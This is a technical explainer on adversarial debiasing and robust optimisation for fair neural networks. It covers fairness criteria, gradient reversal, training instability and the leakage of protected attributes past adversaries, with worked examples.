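# Adversarial debiasing and robust optimisation for fair neural networks: trade-offs and failure modes

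## What is a neural network asked to do when it is asked to be fair?

Adversarial debiasing and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) are two families of methods for training neural networks to treat groups of people fairly. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which are set during training by trial on examples. Lenders, hospitals and employers use neural networks to help decide who gets a loan, a follow-up scan or an interview. A network can do well on a population as a whole and still do badly on one part of it. Adversarial debiasing trains the network so that it does not reveal which group a person belongs to, while DRO puts the most weight in training on the groups or examples where the network does worst.

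In machine learning, "adversarial training" can mean training against a rival network that is trained to predict an attribute such as sex, or training on inputs that the developer has altered to cause mistakes. The first meaning is the main subject here.

### Ordinary training

Both families change a standard recipe. The developer collects examples, each of them an input x (a chest X-ray, say) with a label y (disease or no disease). The network guesses a label for each input, a loss function ℓ turns each guess into a penalty, and the training procedure nudges the network's numbers, written θ, in whatever direction lowers the average penalty. Over n training examples it looks for the θ that minimises

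(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ)).

This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" is the expected loss, and "empirical" means that the loss is averaged over the available data rather than the whole population.

Groups do not appear in the formula. If a group makes up one per cent of the examples, it accounts for one per cent of the terms in the sum, so a network can fail on most of that group while the average hardly moves. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and counted four groups, one for each pairing of hair colour and sex. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. On new photographs the network was right 94.8% of the time on average, but only 41.1% of the time in its worst group.

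The network can be divided into two parts. An encoder g turns the input x into a vector of numbers z = g(x), called the representation. A prediction head h, usually much smaller, turns the representation into a score r = h(z), and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Adversarial debiasing acts on z because all the information the head uses passes through it. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the group from z, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

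The adversary guesses a protected attribute, a trait such as sex, race or age that should not unfairly influence a decision (many papers say "sensitive attribute"). In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) say that a model encodes an attribute when someone can predict it from z better than chance. This condition is easy to meet. A representation that contained only signs of a disease would meet it whenever the disease was more common in one group than in another.

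### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismissed "fairness through unawareness", which means leaving an attribute such as race out of the inputs, as ineffective. The remaining features usually contain "redundant encodings", other ways of predicting the same attribute. ERM favours any feature that lowers the loss, and if the attribute would lower it, a good stand-in will lower it about as much.

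The stand-in can be a combination of many weakly correlated features rather than a single column such as a postcode. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female, far too small to guess anyone's gender from. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, and the two averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess of group from that one feature is right about 54% of the time. With 100 independent features of the same kind the figure is 84%, and with 400 it is nearly 98%. A browsing history has far more than 400 entries, though they are not independent.

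Recent tests on résumés show the same thing with language models. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, took 100 neutral résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnicities and two genders. The models recovered ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 or more and gender with 0.911 or more (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). They identified ethnicity almost entirely from the languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 for ethnicity with every marker present. Its score barely changed when the other markers were removed, but fell to 0.130 when the languages were removed too. The models also favoured résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical. The researchers picked the markers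 from common stereotypes, so ethnicity and gender are probably harder to recover from ordinary résumés.

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job profiles, each under 40 different names, then removed the names and neutralised the gendered job titles. A simple classifier using word frequencies could still reliably distinguish résumés written for women's names from those written for men's, because the models differed slightly in which gender-neutral synonyms they chose for each. Whether a name was Turkish or German left only a weak trace. How much information remains after explicit markers are removed depends on the attribute and the data.

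Some proxies for a protected attribute are details an employer has good reason to consider. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a test in which hiring bias appeared after one line was added to otherwise anonymous résumés, listing membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black or a predominantly white college. Colleges also differ in prestige and region, so race may not explain all of the bias. In medicine, there may be no identifiable feature to delete. *Reading Race* (2021) reported that standard networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, even cropped and degraded ones, although clinical experts could not.

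Amsterdam ran into the problem with a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which is simpler to inspect than a neural network, and none of its 15 input features referred explicitly to gender or racial background. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the first version wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with Western passports. Stand-in features may explain the gap, but so may the training labels, which came from past caseworkers who may have been readier to suspect some applicants than others. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs does not correct either of these.

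Deleting the attribute altogether also leaves the developer unable to test for group fairness, because every such test compares groups.

### Five criteria and 200 loan applicants

Two invented groups, the Blues and the Greens, can illustrate what a fairness check should measure. Each group has 100 loan applicants, and a network approves or refuses each applicant. The label Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay, and the network's decision Ŷ is 1 for an approval.

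| | Blues | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 6 |
| Would default, approved | 12 | 21 |
| Would default, refused | 28 | 49 |

A group's **base rate**, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of its members with the positive label. It is written P(Y = 1 | A = a), where A is the protected attribute and a is one of its values. Here the base rate is 60% for the Blues and 30% for the Greens, and this gap causes most of the difficulties described below.

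**Demographic parity** requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green). The network approves 60 Blues and 45 Greens, so it misses parity by 15 percentage points.

**Equal opportunity** requires that people who deserve the positive decision receive it at the same rate in every group. This rate is the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a). It is 48 out of 60 among the Blues and 24 out of 30 among the Greens, both 80%, so the criterion holds.

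**Equalised odds** also requires the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), to be the same for both groups. It is 30% for the Blues (12 out of 40) and the Greens (21 out of 70), so the network satisfies equalised odds exactly.

**Calibration by group** applies to the score R used to make the decision. A score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of repaying, whichever group the applicant comes from: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r. Suppose the network gives everyone it approves a score of 0.8 and everyone it refuses 0.3. These scores are accurate for the Blues, since 48 of the 60 approved and 12 of the 40 refused would repay. But only 24 of the 45 approved Greens (53%) and 6 of the 55 refused Greens (11%) would repay, so the scores are too high for the Greens and calibration fails.

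**Worst-group accuracy** is the smallest value of P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) over the groups. The network classifies 76 Blues and 73 Greens correctly, so the figure is 73%.

We can compare two other predictors on the same applicants. The first is a network that approves everyone who would repay, plus 20 Blues and 10 Greens who would not. It scores each approved applicant at 0.75 and each refused applicant at 0. The second is a perfect predictor, which approves exactly the people who would repay.

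| | First network | Rival network | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, Blues / Greens | 60% / 45% | 80% / 40% | 60% / 30% |
| True positive rate, Blues / Greens | 80% / 80% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate, Blues / Greens | 30% / 30% | 50% / 14% | 0% / 0% |
| Calibrated in both groups | no | yes | yes |
| Accuracy, Blues / Greens | 76% / 73% | 80% / 90% | 100% / 100% |

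The perfect predictor violates demographic parity by 30 points, twice as much as the flawed first network. To satisfy parity, the lender would have to refuse Blues who would repay, approve Greens who would default, or do both, making at least 30 mistakes in any case. Hardt and colleagues made this objection to parity and one other, that parity can hold while one group gets worse treatment. A lender could approve 40 Blues who are all good risks and 40 Greens chosen at random, of whom about 12 would repay. The approval rates would match, but the Greens would acquire a bad record as borrowers.

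The complaint about perfect prediction assumes that the label deserves to be predicted. If Y records who repaid under terms that were worse for Greens, or whom a biased manager promoted, then predicting it perfectly reproduces the injustice. Equalised odds has the same weakness, because it takes Y as the measure of who deserves what. *Classification* makes this point. No formula can determine whether a label is good enough, and where nobody can agree on an adequate one, *Classification* suggests that the right course may be to stop using supervised learning for the decision.

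### Three aims under one name

The rival network is more accurate than the first for both groups, but it violates equalised odds and has a wider gap in approvals. Whether it is fairer depends on the developer's aim. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have often left their aim unstated, and they distinguish three.

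One fairness goal is group parity, which means making some rate equal across groups. Absolute performance is secondary, so a developer can reach parity by levelling down, which makes results worse for some or all groups and better for none. Methods that hide the protected attribute began with this goal. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, and the classifier head receives no other input, the approval rate must be the same in every group.

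Another aim is the best achievable accuracy for every group, on new data that resembles the training data. Medical researchers tend to prefer this aim, since a worse diagnosis for men doesn't help women. Under this aim, equal accuracy is no longer a reliable sign of success. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will not generally perform equally well across groups, because the groups differ in their inputs and outcomes. Unequal scores can therefore come from a poor model or from a real difference between populations, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

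The remaining aim is good performance on an unbiased population after training on biased data. To define "unbiased", Jones and colleagues split the input into features that the condition causes, such as the look of a skin lesion, and features that the protected attribute causes, such as the pigmentation of the surrounding skin. A population is unbiased if the second set of features adds nothing to the prediction of the label once the first set is known. A network trained on data where pigmentation helped predict the label may come to rely on it, and will then make errors on populations where it doesn't help.

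Machine learning researchers usually test a network on a random part of the dataset that they held out of training. This suits the second aim but can mislead about the third, because the held-out data contain the same biases as the training data, and a network that reproduces them scores well. A proper test needs unbiased data, which are hard to find, and a developer who had them could simply train on them. Researchers mostly use artificial datasets instead, or add a known bias to real ones, but the biases in either may not resemble those of an actual hospital.

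### How a population can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies the shifts that matter for medical images, and a slightly simplified version of its scheme also applies to other data.

The *mix of groups* can change, as when a network trained mostly on older patients is used at a clinic with many young ones. If the relationship between input and label stays the same, and the training data included enough young patients, a sufficiently flexible model should still work well there. Its performance is not guaranteed for kinds of people missing from the training data.

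*Base rates* can change, overall or in one group only. If a model catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else, it will make 40 correct flags and 15 wrong ones per 100 people when half the population are true cases. When only 7% are true cases, it will make about 6 correct flags and 28 wrong ones. Most flags are now wrong, where before most were right, even though the error rates are the same.

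The *look of the inputs* can change even when the underlying condition is the same. The equipment may differ, as when a hospital scanner has a weaker magnet than the one in the research laboratory, or the disease may look different in the new patients.

*Labelling practice* can differ between clinics, so that the same image would get a different label at each. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for this except recalibrating the labels or relabelling some of the data.

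The right correction depends on what has changed in the data. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a light adjustment of the model's outputs can often correct for a change in base rates if nothing else has changed, while methods that correct for a new scanner fail if the base rate has changed. The two changes can affect the model's outputs in similar ways, so they are hard to tell apart from the outputs alone.

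The same kinds of differences also occur between groups within a single dataset. Jones and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, where a larger share of men than women may have the disease, one sex may be diagnosed later and so show more advanced signs, or different hospitals may label men's and women's scans by different rules. A fairness method often has to handle differences between groups and differences between training and use at the same time.

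Amsterdam had both. More than half the cases in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging about 7% of welfare recipients. After finding the bias against people of non-Western nationality, the city reweighted the training examples and retrained the model. The shares of wrongly flagged people became almost equal on the test applications. The city then tried the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports attributed the excess wrong flags to a threshold set too low, which is unsurprising given the gap in base rates and easy to correct. It found no such simple explanation for the reversal of the bias, and the city shelved the pilot that November.

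## How does an adversary train a network to hide a protected attribute?

Adversarial debiasing trains the network against an adversary that predicts the protected attribute. This changes what the network keeps from the training examples, whereas Amsterdam's reweighting changed how much each example counted. If training succeeds, the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, although a new attacker trained afterwards may still recover the attribute.

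### From photographs to people

The method grew out of work on distribution shift. A developer may have thousands of labelled computer-generated images but only unlabelled photographs of the same kinds of object. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted a head trained on the labelled images to work on the photographs too. They trained the encoder to give both collections similar representations, using an adversary that predicted which collection each image came from.

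Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the two collections with two groups of people. They predicted income from US census records while hiding sex, and hospital readmission from patient records while hiding whether the patient was white. At most of the trade-offs they tried between accuracy and demographic parity, their networks outperformed an earlier method that sorted people into clusters. They also trained a decoder, a network that reconstructs the input from the representation, so that other developers could reuse the representation for different predictions.

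### One training step

Call the adversary q, and let a be a person's protected attribute. With z = g(x) as before, training looks for

min over g and h, max over q: E[ℓ(h(z), y)] − λ E[ℓ(q(z), a)],

where E is the average over the training examples. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second is the adversary's loss when it guesses the attribute, with a minus sign in front. The adversary affects only the second term, so it maximises the whole expression by making its own loss small, which means guessing well. The encoder minimises the whole expression, so it lowers the prediction loss and raises the adversary's. The weight λ sets how much prediction loss the encoder will accept for a given rise in the adversary's loss.

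Each training step starts with a small batch of people. The encoder computes their representations, the head predicts their incomes, the adversary predicts their sex, and the software calculates both losses. It then calculates gradients, which measure how quickly each loss would change with a slight increase in a given weight. It uses these to adjust the head's weights to lower the prediction loss and the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss.

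The encoder receives gradients from both. Between the encoder and the adversary, Ganin and Lempitsky inserted a gradient reversal layer, which passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back by −λ. An encoder weight θ therefore changes according to

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_A/∂θ),

where L_Y is the prediction loss, L_A the adversary's loss and μ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The layer has no weights of its own, and standard software can train all three parts together.

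Suppose raising one encoder weight would lower the prediction loss at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.8, because the weight carries information about both income and sex. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training would raise the weight by 0.05 in one step. With λ = 0.5, the reversed gradient subtracts 0.04 from that change, so the weight rises by 0.01. With λ = 1, it subtracts 0.08, so the weight falls by 0.03.

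An encoder can hide the attribute perfectly by giving everyone the same representation, but that representation is useless for prediction. Edwards and Storkey pointed out this trivial solution. Only the prediction and reconstruction losses discourage it, and they may be too weak to prevent it if λ is too large.

### The projection update

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, changed two things. Their adversary receives the main network's output instead of its representation, and they added a term to the update. They call the main network the predictor. With W for its weights, L_P for its loss and L_A for the adversary's, each step moves W against the direction

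∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A,

where every gradient is with respect to W. The first term alone would be ordinary training. The last term does the work of gradient reversal, with α in the place of λ. The middle term is new. It removes from the predictor's gradient the part that lies along the adversary's gradient.

A two-weight example shows why the projection can matter. Suppose the gradient of the predictor's loss is (3, 1), the gradient of the adversary's loss is (2, 0), and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the direction is (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1). Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the first weight falls, and the adversary's loss falls with it. The step has made the protected attribute easier to predict despite the penalty. The projection of (3, 1) onto (2, 0) is (3, 0). Subtracting it as well gives (−1, 1), so the first weight and the adversary's loss both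 rise.

In general, a small step raises the adversary's loss by the step size times α times the squared length of that loss's gradient, however strongly the gradient of the prediction loss opposes it. But the rule also subtracts the projection when the two aims agree, which discards progress on both. The last term is still necessary because without it, no part of the update would be aimed at raising the adversary's loss. Since each step uses a random batch, Zhang and colleagues expected that the predictor would then probably end up helping the adversary.

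### The adversary's inputs select the criterion

Zhang and colleagues give the adversary only the prediction for demographic parity, and both the prediction and the true label for equalised odds. For equal opportunity, they train it only on people with a chosen true label. The prediction is the score before the threshold, because gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no decision.

For the 200 loan applicants, an adversary that sees only the decisions can guess "Blue" for everyone approved and "Green" for everyone refused. It will be right 115 times out of 200, where chance would give 100, so training would push the network to close its 15-point gap in approvals. If the adversary also sees the true label, the decision doesn't help it guess the group. Among applicants who would repay, Blues outnumber Greens two to one whether the network approved them (48 to 24) or refused them (12 to 6).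 Among those who would default, the ratio of Blues to Greens is four to seven in both cases. The network already satisfies equalised odds, so training against this adversary would not push it to change.

In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) chose the fairness criterion by choosing the adversary's training data. On the same census records (the Adult dataset), an adversary trained only on high earners did most to equalise the treatment of high-earning men and women, and one trained only on low earners did the same for low earners. In most cases, training the adversary on just 500 people of known sex, 1.5% of the training set, had a significant effect on the fairness measures. This matters to organisations that know the protected attribute for only a few of their customers.

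Two thirds of the people in the Adult data are men, so an adversary can get most of its guesses right by always guessing "male". When Beutel and colleagues trained the adversary on equal numbers of men and women, the results varied much less from run to run and the fairness gaps shrank further, though accuracy fell somewhat. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, used the loss function to correct for the same imbalance, averaging the adversary's errors within each group before adding the averages together.

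Madras and colleagues also argued for showing the adversary the representation. They considered a company that sells representations to other firms and cannot control how those firms use them. The adversary's score is the share of Blues it identifies correctly, plus the share of Greens, minus one. The best possible score is an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any head trained on the representation, because any head's decisions can serve as guesses about the group. For example, the loan network approves 60% of Blues and refuses 55% of Greens. Guessing "Blue" for every approval and "Green" for every refusal scores 0.60 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15, which equals the network's parity gap, so the best adversary scores at least 0.15.

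The limit holds only for the best possible adversary, and the one used in training may be weaker. An adversary that sees only one head's output can reveal only that head's gap. Madras and colleagues compared this kind of adversary with one that sees the encoder's representation, using the insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age as the protected attribute. They trained an encoder, froze it, and trained new heads for ten other medical predictions with no fairness term. On seven of the ten, their representations gave a smaller equalised odds gap than all four alternatives, which included the output-only adversary.

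If the adversary sees everyone's representation, training pushes towards **marginal invariance**, in which the representation has the same distribution in every group. If it also sees the label, training pushes towards **class-conditional invariance**, in which the distribution is the same across groups among people with the same label.

### What the proofs assume

Zhang and colleagues proved that their method satisfies the chosen criterion under certain conditions. The adversary's loss must be convex in the adversary's own weights and concave in the predictor's weights. The predictor must have some setting of its weights that gives everyone the same output. The adversary must have some setting that ignores the prediction and does as well as any other against such a predictor. The weights of both must also converge.

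Under these conditions, the adversary ends up predicting the protected attribute no better with the predictor's output than without it. The adversary can always ignore that output, so its final loss cannot be higher than the loss from ignoring it. The loss cannot be lower either, because the predictor could make its output constant.

Two further propositions connect this result to fairness. An adversary given only the group shares has an average loss of at least H(A), the entropy of the protected attribute. An ideal adversary that also receives the prediction Ŷ achieves H(A | Ŷ), which is lower unless Ŷ and A are independent. So if an ideal adversary that receives Ŷ cannot get its loss below H(A), demographic parity holds exactly. If it also receives the label Y and cannot get its loss below H(A | Y), equalised odds holds.

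Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not meet the conditions for convergence to a fair solution. A neural network's loss is generally neither convex nor concave. In practice, an adversary may also be too small or too little trained to find every relationship between the prediction and the attribute. If it can learn only linear relationships, its failure to predict the attribute shows only that no linear relationship remains.

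Training can fail to converge even when the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. A simple example has one weight w for the predictor, one weight u for the adversary, and an adversary's loss of w × u. This loss meets both conditions because it is linear in each weight, and a linear function is both convex and concave. The balance point is at w = u = 0, but if both networks take gradient steps at the same time, the weights circle that point and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, they are about 145 times as far from it after 1,000 steps as they were at the start.

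### Cancelling a proxy

A small invented dataset in the same paper shows what a successfully debiased model can look like. Each person belongs to group r = 0 or r = 1 with equal probability. A hidden quality v follows a bell curve centred on r, and two noisy measurements of it, u and w, follow bell curves centred on v, all with a variance of 1. The label is positive when w is above zero. The model receives u and the protected attribute, r.

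Ordinary logistic regression learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Deleting r would not produce parity, because u is higher on average in group 1 and so serves as a proxy for r. With an adversary for demographic parity, the model became roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The weights on u and r are now equal and opposite, so the score depends only on u − r and has the same distribution in both groups because u − r does.

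The model therefore needs the protected attribute r as an input to make its predictions independent of r. Without r, any logistic model that gave u a non-zero weight would score the groups differently, so parity would require a constant prediction.

The cancellation also changes how the model ranks individuals. For someone with u = 1, the true chance of a positive label is about 66% in group 0 and 79% in group 1. The ordinary model predicts 67% and 80%, but the debiased model predicts 77% and 65%, so it gives the lower score to the person who is more likely to have a positive label.

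The same pattern appears in real data. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, applied Zhang and colleagues' method to the Adult data and calculated how much each input contributed to the parity gap. Before debiasing, marital status was a major source of the gap. Afterwards, the contributions of sex and of "relationship", a column with values such as husband and wife, almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other inputs. When they trained a model to ignore the sex column, without an adversary, the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

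### The Adult income experiment

The main 2018 experiment predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute and equalised odds as the fairness criterion. The predictor was a logistic regression, in effect a single-layer network, so the results are weak evidence about deep networks. The adversary, which was about as simple, received the predictor's score and the true label. It had an adjustable number that could sharpen the score into nearly a yes-or-no decision.

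Zhang and colleagues published the counts for the test set. The percentages below follow from them.

| | Women, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, ordinary | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners, predicted low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| Low earners, predicted high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| High earners, predicted low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| High earners, predicted high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
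| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Share predicted high | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates of men and women became similar. The remaining differences were not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives. But the test set included only 590 high-earning women, so the true gap in false negatives could be as wide as five percentage points.

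The gap in false positive rates closed because the model wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more women and 164 fewer men. The false negative rate barely changed for women, so that gap closed because the model missed 222 more high-earning men, which is close to levelling down. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points for women and half a point for men.

The experiment also shows that equalised odds differs from demographic parity. The gap between men and women in the share predicted to earn a high income shrank from 17.2 points to 10.0, and it could not have closed completely without breaking equalised odds. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in positive predictions equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference in base rates. For the loan applicants, that is (0.8 − 0.3) × 30 points, or 15. In the Adult test set, 30.0% of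 men and 10.9% of women were high earners, so the formula gives a little over 9 points. The rest of the 10.0-point gap comes from the small differences that remained between the two groups' error rates.

### Why training is unstable

Zhang and colleagues had to make some adjustments to get these results. They described the method as "hard to get right and often touchy" and said that a wrong setting quickly led to divergence. Their first models on the Adult data also tended to settle in poor solutions that were often closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, the intended criterion.

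Raising α, the weight on defeating the adversary, helped during training. At step t, α was √t, so it was 10 at step 100 and 100 at step 10,000. To prevent divergence, the predictor's step size shrank in proportion to 1/t. The product of α and the step size governs how far the adversary's gradient can move the predictor in one step, and it falls as 1/√t, approaching zero. Early in training, the predictor mostly learns to predict income. Later, the adversary's term dominates the predictor's updates, which keep getting smaller.

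Edwards and Storkey traced part of the difficulty to the balance of strength between the adversary and the encoder. The encoder gets useless gradients from an adversary that guesses badly and hardly any gradient from one that guesses too well. With the usual logarithmic loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the adversary's raw score is one minus the probability it assigns to the correct group, so it is 0.5 when the adversary is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% sure of the correct group. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed 90% and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

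Very strict fairness targets can drive the predictor to the trivial solution of giving everyone the same answer. Begley and colleagues recorded the best accuracy that Zhang and colleagues' method reached on the Adult data at various limits on the equalised odds gap. Accuracy was 84.33% at a limit of 0.02 but dropped to 75.43%, the accuracy of the trivial solution, at 0.01. To address this, Begley and colleagues froze an ordinary trained model and trained only a correction to its output, which kept the result near a good starting point. That version still reached 83.53% at the limit of 0.01, though it produced no model that met 0.005.

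*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) later found the same unreliability across many datasets, in 45,079 experiments on fairness methods. For most methods, a larger fairness weight produced a smaller gap, but results for adversarial debiasing of the output were so scattered that it was hard to control the gap by adjusting its weight. The design of Madras and colleagues, which applies the adversary to the representation, had the steadiest fairness scores during training. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) objects that the comparison used a single hyperparameter setting and pooled results across datasets, which can hide cases where a method does well. Because adversarial training is so sensitive to its settings, this objection weakens the ranking of methods more than the finding of instability.

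*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) reports better results from damping the interaction between the two networks and building up the encoder in stages. It concludes that how much the encoder hides depends heavily on the strength of the adversary it trained against, a limitation that applies to this whole family of methods.

### Correcting measurements from satellites

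Researchers have also used the method outside fairness. Economists and ecologists often use machine learning to measure forest cover from satellite images, then estimate how some cause, such as a new road, affects it. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (Sanford, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) shows how the model's errors can bias that estimate. If the model overestimates forest far from roads and underestimates it close to them, roads will appear to destroy more forest than they do. In a simple regression, the estimate is off by Cov(ν, X)/Var(X), where ν is the measurement error and X is the distance to a road.

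Their adversary tries to predict X, which takes the place of sex or race, from the measurement error. They tested the approach on hand-labelled points in West Africa, using the labels to calculate the correct estimate. An ordinary model overestimated the link between roads and forest loss, while the adversarial model recovered the correct estimate. Raising α from 0 to 1 quickly removed the bias. It also made the measurements of a logistic regression less accurate, but those of a three-layer network became more accurate, perhaps because the adversary discouraged overfitting.

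Unlike in most fairness problems, the researcher here can estimate the remaining bias by regressing the errors on X at the labelled points. Subtracting that estimate from the result is also a simpler correction than training an adversary. In a simulation where the true effect was zero, subtraction worked better than the adversary when labels were scarce, but the adversary gave a more precise answer on the real road data. Sanford and colleagues still found instability. A single run did not always give good results, and the ordinary model, or the hand-labelled points alone, sometimes came closer to the truth.

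## Is the attribute gone once the adversary can no longer find it?

Often the attribute is still in the representation when the adversary's accuracy has fallen to chance. A different classifier, or the same one retrained from scratch, may still find it. Sanford and colleagues could check for leftover bias with a simple regression, but a representation has hundreds of numbers, and traces of the attribute may be spread across them. Developers therefore usually check by training a new classifier, called an attacker, on the finished representations.

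### An attacker built like the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this check on Twitter messages. One of their datasets had about 166,000 training tweets with race labels. An earlier model had inferred the labels from users' locations and words, so they really record dialect (African-American or Standard American English), which is easier to detect from text than race in general. The other dataset had 160,000 training tweets by people of known gender and age. The network predicted either whether a tweet was happy or sad or whether it mentioned another user, tasks that had little to do with these attributes. The researchers judged sentiment from emojis, then deleted the emojis from the tweets. They also deleted the names of mentioned users.

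Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that each group had the same mix of labels. A random guess of the attribute would be right half the time, and race did not help predict sentiment. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running vector. The last vector served as the representation. The adversary was a small network with one hidden layer, connected to the encoder by gradient reversal. The attacker had the same design, and they trained and tested it on the same tweets.

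The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% in all four experiments. The attacker did better every time.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
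| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the attacker then reached 56.0% on the same representations. If leakage is the attacker's accuracy above 50%, adversarial training removed 59% of it in this experiment. It removed 39% of the leakage of race in the mention task, 22% for age and only 16% for gender.

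An attacker with 56% accuracy on a single tweet could do better by combining many tweets from the same author. If the attacker's mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would be right about 89% of the time. Real mistakes are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

Leakage was also worse on new data, which is what a network processes in use. The attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on another 166,000 tweets that had not been used in training. Poor generalisation does not fully explain the leakage, because the encoder had not completely removed the attribute even from its training tweets. Attackers trained and tested on those same tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, whereas complete removal would have held them to 50%.

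Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised its weight λ from 1 to as much as 5, and trained the encoder against up to ten adversaries with different starting weights. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy the most for race in the sentiment task (to 54.8%) and for gender (to 54.1%). For age, the best setting was λ = 5, which lowered the attacker's accuracy to 53.2% and task accuracy to 69.0%. The sentiment network failed to learn its task at all with λ = 5 or with ten adversaries. Widening the adversary did not reliably help. With 5,000 units, the attacker recovered age 60.2% of the time, slightly more than with no adversary.

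The results were no better when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. The attacker scored 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Every wider adversary left more leakage than the standard one, with attacker scores as high as 69.4%. Using five adversaries lowered the score to 58.6%, but using two left it at 70.8%.

### Why a failed adversary proves so little

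The information that a representation Z carries about an attribute A is

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z),

where H(A) is again the attribute's entropy, or uncertainty, and H(A | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the representation. The latter is also the loss of an ideal adversary. A real adversary's loss L_A is higher by an amount that depends on how far its probabilities are from the true ones. It follows that

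I(Z; A) ≥ H(A) − L_A.

With two equally large groups, H(A) is one bit. An adversary that guesses at chance has a loss of about one bit, so the inequality shows only that the representation carries at least zero bits about the attribute, which is true of every representation. An attacker with 56% accuracy raises the lower bound to about 0.01 bits, and a better attacker might raise it further. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise treats its own classifier-based estimates of information as lower bounds. An upper bound requires an argument about all possible classifiers, which no adversary's score can provide.

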